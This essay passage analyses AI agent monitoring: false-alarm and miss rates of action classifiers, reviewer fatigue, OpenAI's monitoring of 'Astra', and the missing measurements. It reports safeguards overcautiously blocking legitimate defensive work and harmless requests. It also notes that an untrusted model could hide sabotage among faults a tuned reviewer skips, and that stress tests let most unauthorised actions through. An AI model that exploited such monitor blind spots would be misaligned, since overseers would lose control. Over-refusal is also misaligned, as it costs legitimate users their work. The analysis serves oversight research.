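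These two points show the same tradeoff as the invented example. In 10,000 actions with 10 unauthorised ones, the first stage alone would catch about nine and raise 850 false alarms, while the full system would catch about eight and raise 40. Most companies would accept missing one more unauthorised action in return for so many fewer false alarms if the damage were moderate and reversible.

A monitor that rarely raises a false alarm on any single action may still interrupt many long tasks. If each legitimate action an agent takes has a 0.4 per cent chance of a false alarm, independently of the rest, a task of 50 actions has an 18 per cent chance of at least one, and a task of 200 actions has a 55 per cent chance. An investigation of an intruder's log could easily take 200 actions. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, which would leave most others uninterrupted but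 make those few very hard to finish.

The classifier did far worse in a stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The testers placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions (19.8 per cent) and let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised ones (81 per cent). The test was meant to be hard, and another Claude model judged the actions, with people verifying its judgements. But penetration testing often involves authorised and unauthorised targets this close together, like the hospital's login server and its neighbour, so there is reason to doubt that the rates of 0.4 and 17 per cent from ordinary coding would hold there.

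OpenAI's automatic review does a similar job in Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that it replaces the user's approval of actions that would reach outside the sandbox. Claw Times reports that in use at OpenAI, the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of these actions. Of all actions, including those that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93 per cent went ahead. These figures imply that only about 8 per cent of all actions needed a review.

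This selectiveness saves a lot of waiting. If a check took five seconds, checking every step of a 200-step task would add about 17 minutes, while checking 8 per cent of the steps would add 80 seconds. The reviewer rejected about 7 actions in 10,000, so it can't have wrongly rejected more than that. In over half of the rejections, Codex found a safer route without interrupting the user. The reviewer also caught 90.3 per cent of overeager actions. These are good results on both measures, though they come from OpenAI's own staff and work, and the sandbox only helps with actions that have to leave it.

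### People as reviewers

Human review isn't a reliable fallback when there are many alerts. Hyrax describes a study in which Anthropic compared people with its classifier on 1,053 dangerous commands. People blocked 143 (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The share people blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after they had seen 50 or more approval requests.

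These were developers approving an agent's commands as they worked, and an engineer who spends 15 minutes on an alert would surely do better. But the decline is worrying for the company with 509 alerts a day. More alerts take more hours to review, and may also make reviewers less effective in each hour. If tired reviewers recognised only half of the real alerts, they would act on only four or five of every nine unauthorised acts the monitor caught.

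Reviewers may pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of individual requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Another explanation is that plans may be wrong more often than single commands. Still, the hospital could sensibly ask its engineer to judge the repair as a whole and use an automatic check for its hundred small steps.

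Developers have also kept alerts rare so that people continue to read them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that nobody can assume code-writing systems are trustworthy, so people must check their work. Yet according to ZenML, OpenAI tuned its automatic code reviewer to make few false claims, even though it then misses some faults, because developers would otherwise stop trusting it. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments. This tuning is sensible for accidental bugs, which later tests may also find, but less suitable for an untrusted model, which might hide sabotage among the less obvious faults that such a reviewer does not report.

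Reviewing work after it is finished causes no delay, but it can't stop an agent's actions before they happen. LLMBase reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was using a monitor to review its internal coding agents' work within 30 minutes of completion. About 1,000 conversations had raised moderate-severity alerts that needed human review, which would take roughly 250 hours at 15 minutes each. The monitor found every case that employees had reported on their own.

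### OpenAI's monitoring of Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it extended monitoring from its own staff to its customers. It now monitors all external work in which Astra can use tools to run programs, change files or act on other systems. OpenAI describes this as a "significant compute cost" but gives no amount.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that the company's own, narrower check, a classifier, uses a small number of extra tokens (the pieces of text by which developers meter computing) for each action. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging users on several plans for these tokens. It planned to do the same for large business customers, who would keep paying for them until then.

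Before Astra's release, OpenAI also announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. According to the OpenAI system card, one part of the automated search for ways around Astra's misuse safeguards used an estimated 200,000 hours on graphics chips, not counting the models that did the attacking. At an assumed $2 an hour, that part would cost $400,000.

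Supervision affects customers mainly by interrupting their work. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. It expected this to affect long-running agents and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. Amelia Glaese, who oversees the company's safety work, said it would try to minimise the disruption (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*).

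OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that a user whose task has paused in ChatGPT or Codex can usually resume it after reading the monitor's findings and comparing them with what the agent did. The monitor stays on and may pause the task again. On a phone, or under an agreement that stops OpenAI from keeping the customer's data, the user gets no detailed explanation and can't resume the task. Hospitals are likely to want such an agreement, so they could get the least help in deciding whether an alert was false.

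The interruption is harder to handle when the hospital's software calls the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, customers have no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. OpenAI tells them not to retry the task automatically and to have someone review any changes the agent has already made. If an agent stops at 3 a.m. with the login software half repaired, an engineer has to find out which changes it finished before the work can safely restart.

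Even with these interruptions, the customer isn't fully protected. The monitor runs alongside the work, so Astra doesn't have to wait for it, but a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts, and stopping the task doesn't undo it. Some API connections produce alerts but don't stop the task automatically, and the monitor doesn't cover one older interface, in which Astra can't use tools. A hospital that disliked interruptions could choose one of the alert-only connections, but it would then need someone to read the alerts immediately.

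Some of the pauses come from Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, notes that Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and offers instructions that make it ask less, such as one saying that it needs no permission for reversible tasks. That instruction would suit a test copy of a hospital's system, but even a reversible change to the live system can hurt a patient, so the hospital should let Astra keep asking there.

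### Defensive work that never starts

Misuse safeguards can also block a task before there is anything to monitor. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate repairs. Astra completed 92 per cent of requests to build an attack that proves a flaw is real with vetted access through Daybreak Blue, but only 2.4 per cent without it, so defenders outside the programme lose nearly all of this help.

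The nonprofit SecureBio tested the safeguards on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2 per cent for Sol's, but they also refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 1 per cent. The models differ in other ways, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference. The test also measured protection against malicious users, so it does not show how much useful work a laboratory would lose by guarding against sabotage by the model.

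For small defenders, applying for an exemption from an AI model's safeguards can take more time and effort than the repair. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. He could presumably have written the fix himself, whereas applying for vetted access meant submitting an identity document, giving up any exemption from data retention and waiting several business days. The delay was out of proportion to the risk in this case, though a single angry account doesn't show how often this happens.

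### The missing measurements

OpenAI's announcements and customer guides for the Astra monitor don't give the share of legitimate tasks it interrupts, its reaction time, or its cost per task. In September, the company promised to keep adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Its developer guide still listed the monitoring in late November, but included no figures showing whether interruptions had become rarer.

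There also appears to be no published curve of safety against usefulness for real defensive work. To draw one, researchers would give the same model the same defensive tasks under several monitor settings. For each setting, they would count the useful repairs completed, the hours people spent on alerts, and the unauthorised acts that got through. Anthropic's figures provide two points, but they cover ordinary coding and don't count repairs lost to monitoring. A hospital therefore can't look up whether halving its false alarms would make its monitor miss one unauthorised act in a hundred or one in three.

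The hospital could measure part of this itself by running the monitor on its work for two weeks without blocking anything, while engineers examined what the monitor flagged. A thousand tasks would be enough to tell a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

Measuring misses takes much more work, because real unauthorised acts are rare and the hospital would have to stage some on a copy of its systems. If it staged 10 and the monitor caught 9, the true catch rate could be from about 55 per cent to almost 100. If it staged 100 and the monitor caught 90, the range would narrow to between 82 and 95 per cent. Both ranges assume that a misaligned model would behave like the people who staged the acts.
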